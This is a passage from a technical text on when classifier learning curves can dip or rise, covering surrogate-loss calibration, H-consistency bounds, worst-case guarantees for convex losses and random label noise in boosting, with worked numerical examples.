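When g is not zero, some small samples give a better classifier than unlimited data would, and others a worse one. In one dimension, with an unbiased threshold, these decreases and increases in error cancel to first order, leaving the effect of curvature. If the error rate curves downwards at θ*, a step in the good direction reduces the error more than an equal step in the bad direction raises it, so scatter in the threshold lowers the average error.

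A smoothed version of the three points, with each point replaced by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, has exactly this shape. When the nearest-mean classifier is trained on n examples, half from each class, its threshold still approaches 1.25 as n grows. The error rate is 0.311 at that threshold, but would be only about 0.02 at a threshold near 0.

The bulk of the positive class is centred at 1, so a threshold of 1.25 lies to the right of its peak. Moving the threshold 0.5 to the left lowers the error rate by 0.172, because the classifier then labels the densest part of the class correctly. Moving it 0.5 to the right raises the error rate by only 0.109, because fewer positive examples lie there.

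The numbers for the expansion follow quickly. The class averages are unbiased, so β is zero. The second derivative of the error rate at 1.25 is −0.317, and the variance of the threshold is 28.4/n, nearly all of it due to the uncertain share of examples around 26. The bracket is ½ × (−0.317) × 28.4, or about −4.5, which gives e(n) ≈ 0.311 − 4.5/n. The exact average is easy enough to calculate for comparison:

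| n | Exact expected error | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.089 | −1.94 |
| 20 | 0.247 | 0.086 |
| 200 | 0.294 | 0.289 |
| 1000 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| unlimited | 0.311 | 0.311 |

The expansion gets the direction right and is accurate for large samples, but at n = 2 it gives a negative error rate, which is impossible. Although the average threshold is 1.25 in both small and large samples, hardly any individual threshold is close to it in a sample of two. Nine times out of ten, the only positive example comes from the main cluster and the threshold lands near 0. The rest of the time, it lands near 12.5.

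The same thing happens with the original three points. Suppose the nearest-mean classifier trains on n random draws and predicts a single label everywhere if it has seen only one class. Its expected error falls from 0.5 after one example to 0.27 after two, 0.17 after three and a minimum of 0.127 after five. It then rises to 0.18 after ten and eventually to 0.45. At n = 5, there is a 77% chance that the sample contains no far examples and about a 6% chance that it is missing a class. Adding examples makes a missing class less likely, but it also makes the sample more likely to include far points.

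Small samples help only when scatter moves enough fits towards the threshold with the lowest error. This happens in the smoothed example because the limiting threshold lies past the peak of the class it cuts. If both classes are bell curves, even of different widths, and the limiting threshold lies midway between their centres, scatter raises the average error at every n. The error curve then falls all the way, even if the nearest-mean limit is not the threshold with the lowest error.

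### Where the 1/n formula fails

The formula holds only if the error rate is smooth, the surrogate optimum is unique, V is finite and n is large compared with the number of parameters. Fukunaga and Hayes found that it was inaccurate when n was too small, in simulations with a Bayes error of 10%. With 64 measurements and three training examples per measurement in each class, the formula predicted an error of 48.9% for the quadratic classifier, while the simulations gave 31.3%. With 50 examples per measurement, the figures were 12.3% and 12.2%. The linear classifier has far fewer quantities to estimate, and for it the formula was already close at three examples per measurement, predicting 13.0% against a simulated 13.2%.

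With discrete inputs, the curve can dip even when the bracket is zero. In the original three-point example, there are no examples close to the threshold of 1.25, so a small shift changes nothing. Both g and K are zero, and so is the bracket, yet the curve dips badly. The error still varies with n because an unusual training set can push the threshold across the point at x = 1. For large n, the chance of this shrinks exponentially, faster than any power of n. The invented market behaves in the same way, so the bracket can't be used to predict the shape of either curve.

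The formula fails for a different reason in the version of Loog and Duin's problem with evenly spread classes. Both class averages and their midpoint approach zero, but chance determines which average is larger at any sample size. An arbitrarily small change in the averages can therefore flip the classifier's predictions on both sides of the boundary. This makes the error rate jump, so it has no gradient there to use in the expansion.

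The curve can still be worked out for linear discriminant analysis with equal numbers from both classes. Suppose that a few more outer examples than expected fall on the right. The outer average then lies to the right of the inner one, so the classifier assigns the right side to the outer class. The same surplus moves the midpoint to the right, which frees some inner examples from misclassification. A surplus on the left helps in the mirror-image way. Nearly every chance deviation is thus a helpful one, because the outer average varies much more than the inner average does. For large n the result is

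e(n) ≈ 0.5 − 0.55/√n.

The error is about 0.445 at n = 100 and 0.494 at n = 10,000. It rises towards one half far more slowly than it would under a 1/n formula, and an analyst could easily mistake the last stretch of such a curve for a plateau.

### Does a rise require forgetting?

A recent paper offers a competing account of curves that turn the wrong way. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, models experience as a list of situations, each of which the learner either has or has not mastered. Situation k occurs with probability pₖ, and qₖ is the probability that the learner has mastered it by a given time. The learning level is the sum of pₖqₖ. If w is the chance of mastering a situation and nothing is ever forgotten, then one more step changes q by

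w(1 − q),

which is never negative. The learning level cannot fall. Novikov concludes that any observed non-monotone curve requires either forgetting or a change in how often the situations occur.

In the invented market, the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the situations do not change in frequency. The classifier refits on the whole training set every time, so no past example is lost or given less weight. The expected error still rises from 0.378 after 11 examples to 0.640 after 201. So if forgetting means losing experience, the conclusion is false outside Novikov's model.

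The claim that the classifier forgets would hold if "forgetting" meant any fall in the probability of making the better prediction. For small moves, the better prediction is that they continue, and the probability that the classifier predicts this falls from 0.82 at n = 11 to 0.13 at n = 201. But the claim would then be true by arithmetic and wouldn't explain the drop, because with fixed frequencies pₖ, a sum of pₖqₖ can fall only if some qₖ falls.

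The explanation is an effect that psychologists call interference. The market classifier has one parameter, w, for small and large moves alike, so a large move that pushes w below zero also changes the prediction for every small one. Novikov states that the model does not represent interference, transfer or generalisation, and adds that other models could presumably offer other explanations. With that qualification the proposition is sound, but it concerns learners that store each situation separately, which a linear classifier does not do.

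The same paper splits the excess error into a fixed part, due to the limits of the model class, and a part due to incomplete experience. According to the paper, the second part decreases as the sample grows. Its general setup has the learner minimise the same loss that later measures its performance, whereas in surrogate training the two losses differ. In the market example, the best linear classifier has an error rate of 0.31, so the part attributed to incomplete experience is 0.068 after 11 examples and 0.38 with unlimited data, even though experience is then complete.

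## When is dipping impossible?

A learner cannot dip if unlimited data leads it to the error optimum. Write F for the model class and R_F for the error rate of its error optimum. Every classifier that the learner can return belongs to F, so its error rate is at least R_F, whatever the training set. The average over training sets then has the same floor:

e(n) ≥ R_F for every n.

A dip requires e(n) < e(∞) for some finite n, which is impossible if e(∞) = R_F. This holds for any loss and any distribution.

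The floor also limits how deep a dip can be, since the error can fall at most e(∞) − R_F below its limiting value, e(∞). In the invented market this maximum is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, and the actual dip is 0.31 deep.

A good limit does not make the curve fall steadily, as the early rise of the nearest-neighbour rule showed.

### A bad limit without a dip

When the limit is worse than the error optimum, whether the curve dips depends on the error at small sample sizes. For a classifier with a single weight w and no constant, the curve always dips in this case. Let the better sign of w have error rate r < 1/2, so the worse sign, which the classifier has in the limit, has error rate 1 − r. After one example with nonzero input, any convex loss with a negative slope at zero gives w the sign that fits that example. This is the better sign with probability 1 − r, so the expected error is e(1) = 2r(1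 − r), which is always less than the limiting error of 1 − r.

A classifier with a threshold to learn can have a bad limit and no dip. Suppose the negative class is a bell curve centred at −1 with standard deviation 1, and the positive class is an equally frequent one centred at 1 with standard deviation 2. The learner sees n/2 examples from each, puts its threshold midway between the two averages and always predicts +1 to the right. Its threshold approaches 0, where the error rate is 0.2336. A threshold of 0.24 would do slightly better, at 0.2297. The learning curve is

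e(n) = ½ Φ(−1/√(1 + 2.5/n)) + ½ Φ(−1/√(4 + 2.5/n)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Both terms shrink as n grows. The expected error is 0.292 at n = 2, 0.250 at n = 10 and 0.235 at n = 100, so it approaches its limit from above and never benefits from the better threshold nearby.

### Calibrated losses

To know whether a limit is good, it helps to start with a single input x. Let η be the probability that its label is +1. A score α at this input has expected loss

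C(α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) call a loss φ classification-calibrated if forbidding scores with the correct sign strictly raises the lowest possible value of C for every η other than one half. Here η is the probability that an input's label is positive, and C is the expected loss at that input. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when its derivative at zero exists and is negative. The slope of C at zero is (2η − 1)φ′(0), so when φ′(0) is negative, C falls as the score moves from zero towards the more likely label.

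The loss must have a derivative at zero, and a decreasing convex loss can fail solely because it lacks one. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for negative margins m and e^(−m) for positive ones, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. At an input where 40% of labels are +1, the best score under this loss is 0, which favors neither label even though −1 is likelier.

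Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, worked out the best score at each input for the usual losses. All of them have the right sign:

| Loss | Best score | At η = 0.7 | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if the excess loss is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.40 | θ² | 0.10 |
| Hinge | +1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | 1 | θ | 0.01 |
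| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 | ½(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) | 0.14 |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.42 | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.14 |

The last two columns belong to a bound on the error rate. Write L(f) for the expected surrogate loss of f, L* for the lowest value that any function can reach, and R* for the error rate of the Bayes classifier. Then

ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ L(f) − L*.

The proof starts from a single input, where a wrong decision raises the error rate by |2η − 1| and the surrogate loss by at least ψ(|2η − 1|). Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the inequality still holds after averaging over inputs. Zhang had already proved a bound of this kind using a power of the excess loss. Bartlett and colleagues found the function ψ that makes the bound as tight as possible. For every θ between 0 and 1, some distribution and some f come arbitrarily close to equality.

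### Why calibration needs a rich class

Both L* and R* refer to all functions, not to the members of F. If L_F is the lowest expected loss in F, the right-hand side of the bound splits in two:

L(f) − L* = (L(f) − L_F) + (L_F − L*).

More data brings L(f) − L_F to zero but does not change L_F − L*. If F contains the best score function, L_F equals L* and the limit has the Bayes error rate, so the floor argument rules out a dip. It is not enough for F to contain a function that makes the same decisions as the Bayes classifier, because L_F can still exceed L*.

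In the invented market, the hinge fit with unlimited data is w = −1, with an expected loss of 0.9904. The lowest hinge loss of any function is 0.60, so the bound allows an excess error of up to 0.3904. The actual excess is 0.69 − 0.30 = 0.39. The bound is correct and nearly exact, but it does not prevent this large excess error. A positive w has an excess error of 0.01, but its hinge loss is never below 1.

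One remedy is to let the class of classifiers grow with the sample. Zhang shows that certain kernel methods, which fit a linear classifier to transformed inputs, approach the Bayes error on every distribution if the penalty on complexity shrinks at a suitable rate, so their learning curves cannot dip. But they may need a great deal of data to get near that error, and the guarantee does not cover classifiers that stay linear in the original inputs.

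### Linearly separable data

Ben-David and colleagues say that dipping is also impossible on separable data. They remark that when some linear classifier makes no errors, minimising a convex loss gives zero error if and only if the loss is calibrated.

Squared loss is a counterexample to the remark. It is calibrated, because its derivative at zero is −2, yet the least-squares threshold for the separable points at −1, 1 and 26 misclassifies 45% of the data. Ben-David and colleagues only consider inputs within distance 1 of the origin, but the counterexample still holds under that restriction. Dividing all three inputs by 26 also divides the threshold by 26, so the error rate stays at 45%.

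The safety claim holds for hinge, squared hinge, logistic and exponential loss, which never increase as the margin grows. If a linear classifier makes no errors, all its margins are positive, so multiplying its coefficients by an ever larger factor makes every margin grow without limit and the expected loss approach zero. A misclassified example has a loss of at least φ(0), so the error rate of any f is at most L(f)/φ(0). Driving the loss to zero therefore drives the error rate to zero. The argument fails for squared loss, which penalises margins above 1.

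A linear classifier therefore cannot dip on separable data if it is trained with one of those four losses and without a fixed penalty on its coefficients. A classifier trained with least squares can still dip on such data, as it did on the points at 0, 1 and 9.

### Restricting decisions and restricting scores

Sometimes the Bayes classifier is not allowed, for reasons unrelated to the data. For example, a lender may be required never to refuse a high-rated applicant while accepting a low-rated one. In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2026) examine which losses still lead to the best classifier that such a rule permits.

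Suppose the lender's ratings are poor. Low-rated applicants make up 20% of the total and 80% of them repay, while only 40% of the high-rated ones do. The Bayes classifier would accept the low-rated applicants and refuse the others, which the rule forbids. Refusing everyone has an error rate of 0.48, accepting everyone 0.52, and accepting only high-rated applicants 0.64. If the classifier may use any scores whose signs respect the rule, the two better options exceed the unconstrained minimum of each loss by these amounts:

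| Loss | Refuse everyone | Accept everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Error count | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Hinge | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Squared | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Logistic | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| Exponential | 0.040 | 0.016 |

Only hinge loss penalizes wrong decisions in proportion to the errors they add. With squared loss, a wrong decision at an input adds (2η − 1)² to the expected loss, which is 0.36 for a low-rated applicant and 0.04 for a high-rated one, while the error rate rises by 0.6 and 0.2. Squared loss therefore gives too little weight to mistakes on uncertain cases, and a classifier that minimizes it accepts the large group of doubtful applicants. Logistic and exponential loss have the same effect.

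Kitagawa and colleagues prove that a calibrated loss ranks sets of decisions in the same order as the error rate on every distribution if and only if a wrong decision raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to |2η − 1|, where η is the probability of the positive class given the input. Among the losses in common use, only hinge loss meets this condition. If the class constrains only the decisions, the classifier that minimises hinge loss therefore also has the lowest error in the class, even when the class excludes the Bayes classifier.

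Minimizing hinge loss finds the best monotone classifier when the scores may be any non-decreasing function, but can miss it when the scores must lie on a straight line. This is why hinge loss led to the worse of two classifiers in the invented market. The scores there have the form wx, so a classifier that gives small moves a score of 1 has to give large moves a score of 1,000. If the classifier could use any scores, the lowest hinge loss would be 0.61 for predicting that every move continues and 0.99 for predicting that every move reverses. The difference of 0.38 matches the difference in error rates, and minimizing hinge loss would select the better rule. Kitagawa and colleagues report a similar failure with three inputs.

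They also give two conditions that together make hinge loss safe for a class with scores between −1 and 1:

- Moving the cut-off from 0 to any other level t always yields a permitted set of decisions.
- For every permitted set of decisions, the class contains the function that scores exactly +1 and −1 accordingly.

Hinge loss is the straight line 1 − m for margins m between −1 and 1. If we draw a cut-off t uniformly at random from that range, the average of the resulting ±1 decisions equals the score, provided the score is also in that range. The expected hinge loss of f is therefore twice the average error rate of those decisions. That average cannot be lower than the best permitted error rate, and the ±1 function for the best permitted classifier attains it.

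Linear scores with a constant term, limited to values between −1 and 1, satisfy the cut-off condition because every cut-off gives another half-space, but they fail the other condition, which requires including the ±1 functions. Non-decreasing functions satisfy both. Fitting them by hinge loss is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that the resulting error rate approaches that of the best monotone classifier, so this learner cannot dip.

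The result requires an exact minimiser of the hinge loss. Suppose two inputs are equally common, x = 1 always has label +1, x = 2 always has label −1, and the scores may not decrease as x increases. Scoring both inputs 0 gives the lowest possible hinge loss, 1, and an error rate of one half. Scores of −0.01 and 0.01, respectively, give a hinge loss of 1.01 and misclassify both inputs. Training on a finite sample does not by itself cause this problem, because the theorem holds for every distribution, including the one that gives each training example equal weight. An exact hinge fit therefore makes the fewest possible mistakes on the training set, but a fit from an optimiser that stops slightly early may make more.

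### Bounds for a restricted class

Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong have developed bounds since 2022 that take the model class into account from the start. They call them H-consistency bounds, after the usual letter for a class of hypotheses. The ideal version would be

R(f) − R_F ≤ Γ(L(f) − L_F),

where Γ is an increasing function that is continuous at zero with Γ(0) = 0. It would abolish dipping, because the surrogate optimum would have to be an error optimum too. The market shows that no such bound can hold for linear classifiers on every distribution.

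The general bound that Zhong (2025) derives in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* has an extra term on each side:

R(f) − R_F + M_R ≤ Γ(L(f) − L_F + M_L).

M_L, the minimizability gap of the surrogate loss, is L_F minus the expected loss from choosing the best member of F separately for each input. M_R is the same quantity for the error rate. At the surrogate optimum, L(f) equals L_F, so the bound still allows the error rate of f to exceed R_F by up to Γ(M_L) − M_R. Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the distribution that one "cannot hope to estimate or minimize".

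For hinge loss in the invented market, Γ(t) = t, M_L = 0.9904 − 0.60 = 0.3904, and M_R = 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01. By the bound, the error of the surrogate optimum is at most 0.3804 higher than that of the error optimum, and the actual difference is 0.38.

These figures match those from the 2006 bound because R_F and L_F cancel on their respective sides, leaving the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. This happens whenever the members of F can produce any score at any given input, as wx can wherever x is not zero. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) shows that the gap is at most L_F − L*, but in this case the two are equal, so that result does not help either.

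The newer bounds add information when the class limits the scores. For linear classifiers whose constant b lies between −B and B, Zhong finds that Γ(t) = t/min(B, 1) for hinge loss. If B = 0.1, an excess loss of 0.01 can then occur with an excess error of 0.1, compared with 0.01 when B is at least 1, even if both gaps are zero. The limit on b matters because the score at x = 0 equals b.

Recent work has mostly improved Γ. Smooth losses such as logistic loss have a bound that grows like a square root, which is why an excess loss of 0.01 allowed an excess error of 0.14. Hinge loss has a linear bound, but its kink slows optimisation. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) introduces a smooth loss with a linear bound. This loss is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and bends smoothly outside that range. In a test on images with some wrong labels, it beat the usual logistic-type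 loss by 2.6%. However, its bound still contains the gap terms. The new loss is convex with a slope of −1 at zero, so by the sign argument it has the same learning curve in the invented market as the other four losses, including the dip.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends H-consistency to preference learning, where a model ranks pairs of answers, and assumes that the model separates every pair by a minimum margin.

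### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

If a probability model is well specified, maximum likelihood normally approaches the true distribution as the sample grows. A classifier derived from the fitted model then approaches the Bayes classifier, so it cannot dip. This does not rule out a temporary rise in error. Viering and Loog wrote that they knew of no result showing that maximum likelihood improves with every additional example, even under a correct model.

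Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, gave the first nontrivial proofs that maximum likelihood estimators improve on average with more data for certain families of distributions. They measure performance by excess log-loss, the average amount by which the log-probability of new data is lower under the fitted model than under the true distribution. For normal distributions with an unknown covariance matrix, the expected excess log-loss falls strictly with every new example, whether or not the mean is known. The same holds for Gamma distributions with a known shape and an unknown scale. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, produced all the proofs.

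The simplest case is a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance. Its maximum likelihood estimate is the average of the squared observations, and the expected excess log-loss is

½ [digamma(n/2) − ln(n/2) + 2/(n − 2)] for n > 2,

where digamma is the derivative of the logarithm of the Gamma function. This gives 0.816 at n = 3, 0.365 at n = 4, 0.227 at n = 5 and 0.073 at n = 10. Each new example also helps less than the one before it. With one or two observations the expected loss is infinite, because the estimated variance can be very close to zero.

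For normal data in d dimensions with a known mean, the expected loss is infinite up to n = d + 1, so the theorem applies only to larger samples, just past the sizes where peaking typically occurs. Sellke and Yin point out that their result covers linear regression with normal inputs and noise. Nakkiran found a rise in error in that setting, but it happens while n is below d, so the two results do not conflict.

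The theorem requires the model to be correct. When the data do not come from a normal distribution, the expected log-loss of a fitted normal distribution can rise with more data. A falling log-loss also does not imply a falling error rate, so the theorem does not rule out a temporary rise or a peak in the error rate of a classifier built from two fitted normal distributions.

A stronger assumption rules out dipping in the average error rate. Suppose the true distribution is drawn from a known prior, and the learner uses that prior to choose the prediction with the lowest expected error given its data. An additional example then cannot raise the error rate averaged over the prior, because the learner could ignore it. The error rate may still rise for a particular distribution.

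## How much error can a surrogate loss cost?

The gap in error between the surrogate optimum and the error optimum caps the depth of any dip. Without conditions on the data, that cap is nearly useless. On the four-point distribution of Ben-David and colleagues, the surrogate optimum errs on 99% of cases while another linear classifier errs on 1%. But that distribution puts nearly all examples extremely close to the good classifier's boundary. Ben-David and colleagues also work out how high the surrogate optimum's error can be when most examples are farther from that boundary, and later work examines the same question under other conditions.

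These results concern e(∞), the limit of the learning curve. By themselves they don't show a dip, because a curve can reach a bad limit without ever rising, as it did for the two bell curves of unequal width.

### The misclassification error guarantee

The inputs are scaled so that every x lies within distance 1 of the origin, and the score is f(x) = w·x + b. The classifier's margin error is the probability that y·f(x) is below 1, which includes mistakes and correct predictions with scores less than 1 from zero. If w has length at most B, an example with y·f(x) of at least 1 lies at least 1/B from the boundary, or 0.1 when B = 10.

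The misclassification error guarantee of a loss is the highest error rate that its surrogate optimum can have across all distributions where some linear classifier with ‖w‖ ≤ B has a margin error of at most ν. The limit on ‖w‖ applies only to this comparison classifier, so training may return any linear classifier.

For hinge loss, the surrogate optimum has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν if the good classifier's scores stay between −B and B, as they do when b = 0. The good classifier's hinge loss is zero on every example with a margin of at least 1, and it is at most B + 1 on the others, so its expected hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The surrogate optimum's expected hinge loss is no higher. Since each mistake adds at least 1 to the hinge loss, the surrogate optimum's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. With ν = 0.01 and B = 10, this bound is 0.11.

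This argument does not require linear scores, so it extends to any model class whose scores stay in the same range. It becomes vacuous when ν reaches 1/(B + 1). For larger ν, the four-point distribution raises the guarantee of every convex loss to 1.

### What every convex loss has to pay

No convex loss does much better than hinge loss in the worst case. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the guarantee of any convex loss is at least

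min(ν(B + 1)/2, 1/2),

which is half the upper bound for hinge loss until it reaches one half. They use a distribution on three points. For ν = 0.01 and B = 10 it looks like this, with a share β still to choose:

| x | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0.01 |
| −0.1 | −1 | β |
| 0.1 | +1 | 0.99 − β |

The classifier f(x) = 10x misclassifies only the far examples at −1. Their margin is −10, so the classifier's expected hinge loss is 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. A constant score of 1 misclassifies the examples at −0.1 instead, and its expected hinge loss is 2β. If β is below 0.055, the constant has the lower loss, so hinge training selects it, although it may make more than five times as many mistakes.

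Leverage explains why other convex losses fail here too. The scores at −0.1 and 0.1 determine the line, so raising the score at −0.1 by 1 while holding the score at 0.1 fixed raises the score at −1 by 5.5, or (B + 1)/2 in general. When the score at −0.1 is zero, the examples there push it down with a force of β times the steepness of the loss at margin 0. The far examples, at −1, push it up with a force of 0.01 × 5.5 times the steepness at their own margin, which is at least as great because that margin is negative and the loss is convex. If β is below 0.055, the upward push wins, and the fit misclassifies the examples at −0.1 by giving them a positive score.

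The stronger the loss pulls on distant mistakes, the more examples at −0.1 it sacrifices. Setting the two pushes equal gives the break-even point for each loss:

| Loss | Pull on the far examples, relative to the pull at margin 0 | Largest β that the fit gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.055 |
| Logistic | 2 | 0.110 |
| Squared and squared hinge | 4.3 | 0.238 |
| Exponential | 7.9 | 0.432 |

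With β = 0.42, the exponential-loss optimum misclassifies the examples at −0.1 and −1, for an error rate of 0.43. Hinge, logistic and squared loss each give an error rate of 0.01 on the same data.

Ben-David and colleagues also derive lower bounds for particular losses. These bounds rest on the cost of distant mistakes. At a margin of −10, one mistake costs 11 in hinge loss, 121 in squared hinge loss and about 22,000 in exponential loss. As B grows, training therefore prefers a classifier with more mistakes that each cost less. For squared hinge loss the guarantee is at least

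min(ν(B − 1)²/128, 1/8),

and it grows quadratically in B for any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The bound for logistic loss grows only linearly, as for hinge loss. The constants are loose: the squared-hinge bound doesn't exceed the general one until B is about 67.

For exponential loss, the paper gives the bound min(ν(e^B − 1)/(2(e² − 1)), 1/8), which is 0.125 at ν = 0.01 and B = 10. This seems to be a mistake, because substituting exponential loss into the paper's general formula gives e^((B−1)/4) instead of e^B. With that change, the bound still grows exponentially in B but is only 0.0066 at B = 10. The 0.125 figure still holds, because the three-point distribution already forces an error of 0.43.

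In that case the curve does dip, though proving it takes a separate argument. A sample of ten has a 90% chance of containing both labels and no far example. Minimizing exponential loss then produces a classifier that separates the sample and has an error rate of 0.01. Even if every other sample led to the worst possible classifier, the average error would be below 0.11, which is under the limit of 0.43.

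### A ceiling that falls while the error rises

With a finite sample, there is sampling error as well. For hinge loss in high dimensions, Ben-David and colleagues combine the two into a bound on the expected error after n examples:

e(n) ≤ 2(B + 1)ν + O(B²/n).

More data shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The paper uses this to argue that hinge loss keeps its worst-case advantage in high dimensions, even though the sampling error of squared loss can shrink quickly. The best comparable bound for squared loss in that setting is of order ν(B − 1)² + B²/n.

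Like the general learning-theory bounds, this ceiling can fall while the actual error rises. On the three-point distribution with β = 0.04, hinge training with unlimited data predicts +1 everywhere, for an error rate of 0.04. If a small sample happens to contain both labels but no far examples, the cut-off lands at zero and the error rate is 0.01. The expected error falls from 0.077 after one example to 0.035 after five and a minimum of about 0.024 after 40. It then rises to 0.034 after 1,000 examples and approaches 0.04. Over the same range, the ceiling falls towards 0.22.

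### Well-behaved inputs

The bad examples so far put all their probability on a few points. A surrogate loss can add less error when the inputs are spread smoothly. OPT is the lowest error rate of any linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin.

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) proved in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* that gradient descent on logistic loss reaches an error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, if very large inputs are rare and the inputs don't concentrate near any plane through the origin. Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction satisfy both conditions.

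Their proof takes the best classifier, stretches its coefficients to length V, and adds up its surrogate loss over three groups of examples:

- The mistakes have probability OPT, and their average loss is at most of order V, up to logarithms.
- Correctly classified examples within distance γ of the boundary have probability of order γ, because inputs don't pile up there. Each has a loss of at most about 1.
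- Correctly classified examples farther away have almost no loss once V is somewhat larger than 1/γ.

The total is of order OPT/γ + γ, up to logarithms. Choosing γ = √OPT balances the two terms and gives a bound of order √OPT. If OPT is 0.0001, for example, the bound is of order 0.01. When no examples lie within distance γ of the best boundary, the middle group disappears and the bound becomes OPT/γ, which has the same form as the (B + 1)ν of Ben-David and colleagues. The proof needs a loss that grows at most linearly on mistakes. With exponential loss, the first group's contribution to the bound would grow like e^V.

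Frei and colleagues left open whether error on the order of √OPT can actually occur or whether their bound reflects a weakness in the proof. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can occur, by constructing a two-dimensional distribution that meets the conditions and on which the classifier that minimizes logistic loss has an error rate of at least √OPT/(60π).

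Most of the probability in the example lies on a disc, with correct labels on either side of a vertical boundary. Two small squares with wrong labels account for OPT. They keep the coefficients from growing beyond order 1/√OPT, because larger scores would add too much loss on the squares. Two thin strips of width √OPT run along the boundary, one at the upper right and one at the lower left. The vertical boundary classifies them correctly, but the limit on the coefficients keeps their scores small. Tilting the boundary raises these scores and so reduces the logistic loss on the strips. The boundary tilts by an angle of order √OPT and misclassifies a slice of the disc of about that size.

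The constant 60π is about 188, so the lower bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below roughly 0.00003. When OPT is one in a million, the error must be at least about five times OPT. The result therefore establishes how the error scales as OPT becomes very small, but implies little about data where the best classifier errs on 5% of cases.

The sharp edges of the strips matter. Ji and colleagues show that if the density of the inputs changes gradually as one moves around the origin, the logistic optimum has an error of order OPT, up to logarithms. Without this smoothness, one more round of training gives the same rate:

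1. Fit logistic regression. The direction v of the result is within an angle of order √OPT of the best one, up to logarithms and a small target error.
2. Starting from v, run stochastic gradient descent on the loss max(0, −m), a hinge loss with its corner moved to zero, while keeping w·v at least 1.

This loss is zero on correct examples, so the thin strips no longer affect a boundary that already classifies them correctly. Minimizing it alone would be useless, because w = 0 makes it zero everywhere. The constraint w·v ≥ 1 excludes that solution, but the first step must supply a good v. The theorem covers the best classifier found during the second step, which may not be the last, so a user would still have to identify it, for instance with held-out data.

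Some excess error is unavoidable with a single convex loss. Frei and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors that, for Gaussian inputs, the minimizer of any such loss can have an error of order OPT·√log(1/OPT). This is close to OPT, and a dip can be no deeper than e(∞) − OPT, so large dips require data that don't meet these conditions.

### Random label noise

Wrong labels can come from random classification noise as well as from an adversary. This noise flips each label independently with the same probability η < 1/2. A linear classifier that is perfect on the clean data is still the best one on the noisy data, where its error rate is η.

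Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, the journal version of their 2008 conference paper, proved that training can still miss it completely. Their result covers every smooth, convex loss that decreases towards zero, which includes logistic and exponential loss. For any such loss and any noise rate above zero, they construct four training examples, all with label +1:

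- one at (1, 0)
- two at (γ, −γ), the "penalizers"
- one at (γ, 5γ), the "puller".

The classifier w = (1, 0) gets all four examples right. With noise, a share η of the copies at (1, 0) carries the label −1, so a large first coefficient increases the surrogate loss. The scores of the other three examples must then come mainly from the second coefficient. Increasing this coefficient raises the puller's score five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's, so the fitted coefficient is positive and both penalizers are misclassified.

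With logistic loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.02, the fit is about w = (2.5, 9.3). The score is 2.5 at (1, 0), 0.98 at the puller and −0.14 at the penalizers. The error rate on the clean data is one half. Neither stopping the training early nor fixing a limit on the coefficients in advance prevents this kind of failure.

Long and Servedio also ran a version with 21 yes-or-no features, 4,000 examples and 10% label noise. A majority vote of the features would have erred only on the flipped labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost (exponential loss), 30% for LogitBoost (logistic loss) and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly on mistakes.

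One response was to use a non-convex loss. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) introduced one and reported much better results than AdaBoost and LogitBoost on Long and Servedio's problem. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) also used a non-convex loss. The drawback is that a local minimum of the training loss need not be a global one.

In 2015, Brendan van Rooyen and co-authors proposed another response, the "unhinged" loss 1 − m, which is convex like hinge loss but can fall below zero. When the length of w is limited, the w that minimises this loss points in the direction of the average of yx. Flipping a share η < 1/2 of the labels multiplies that average by 1 − 2η but doesn't change its direction, so the noise doesn't affect the classifier.

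But immunity to noise doesn't make the classifier accurate. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) gave a noise-free example in which a quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter near (0, 1) and half at (γ, −2γ), all with label +1. For γ = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20). Used as the weight vector, it gives the last group a score of −0.006, so half of the data is misclassified, although another linear classifier could get every point right. They acknowledge that unhinged loss has performed reasonably on natural data.

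A third group, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), concludes in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model class causes the failure, rather than the loss or the boosting. They trained other model classes on Long and Servedio's data with the same kinds of convex loss. Their algorithm can boost decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other models, and with these it learns the Bayes classifier at any noise rate. It still fails with linear classifiers.

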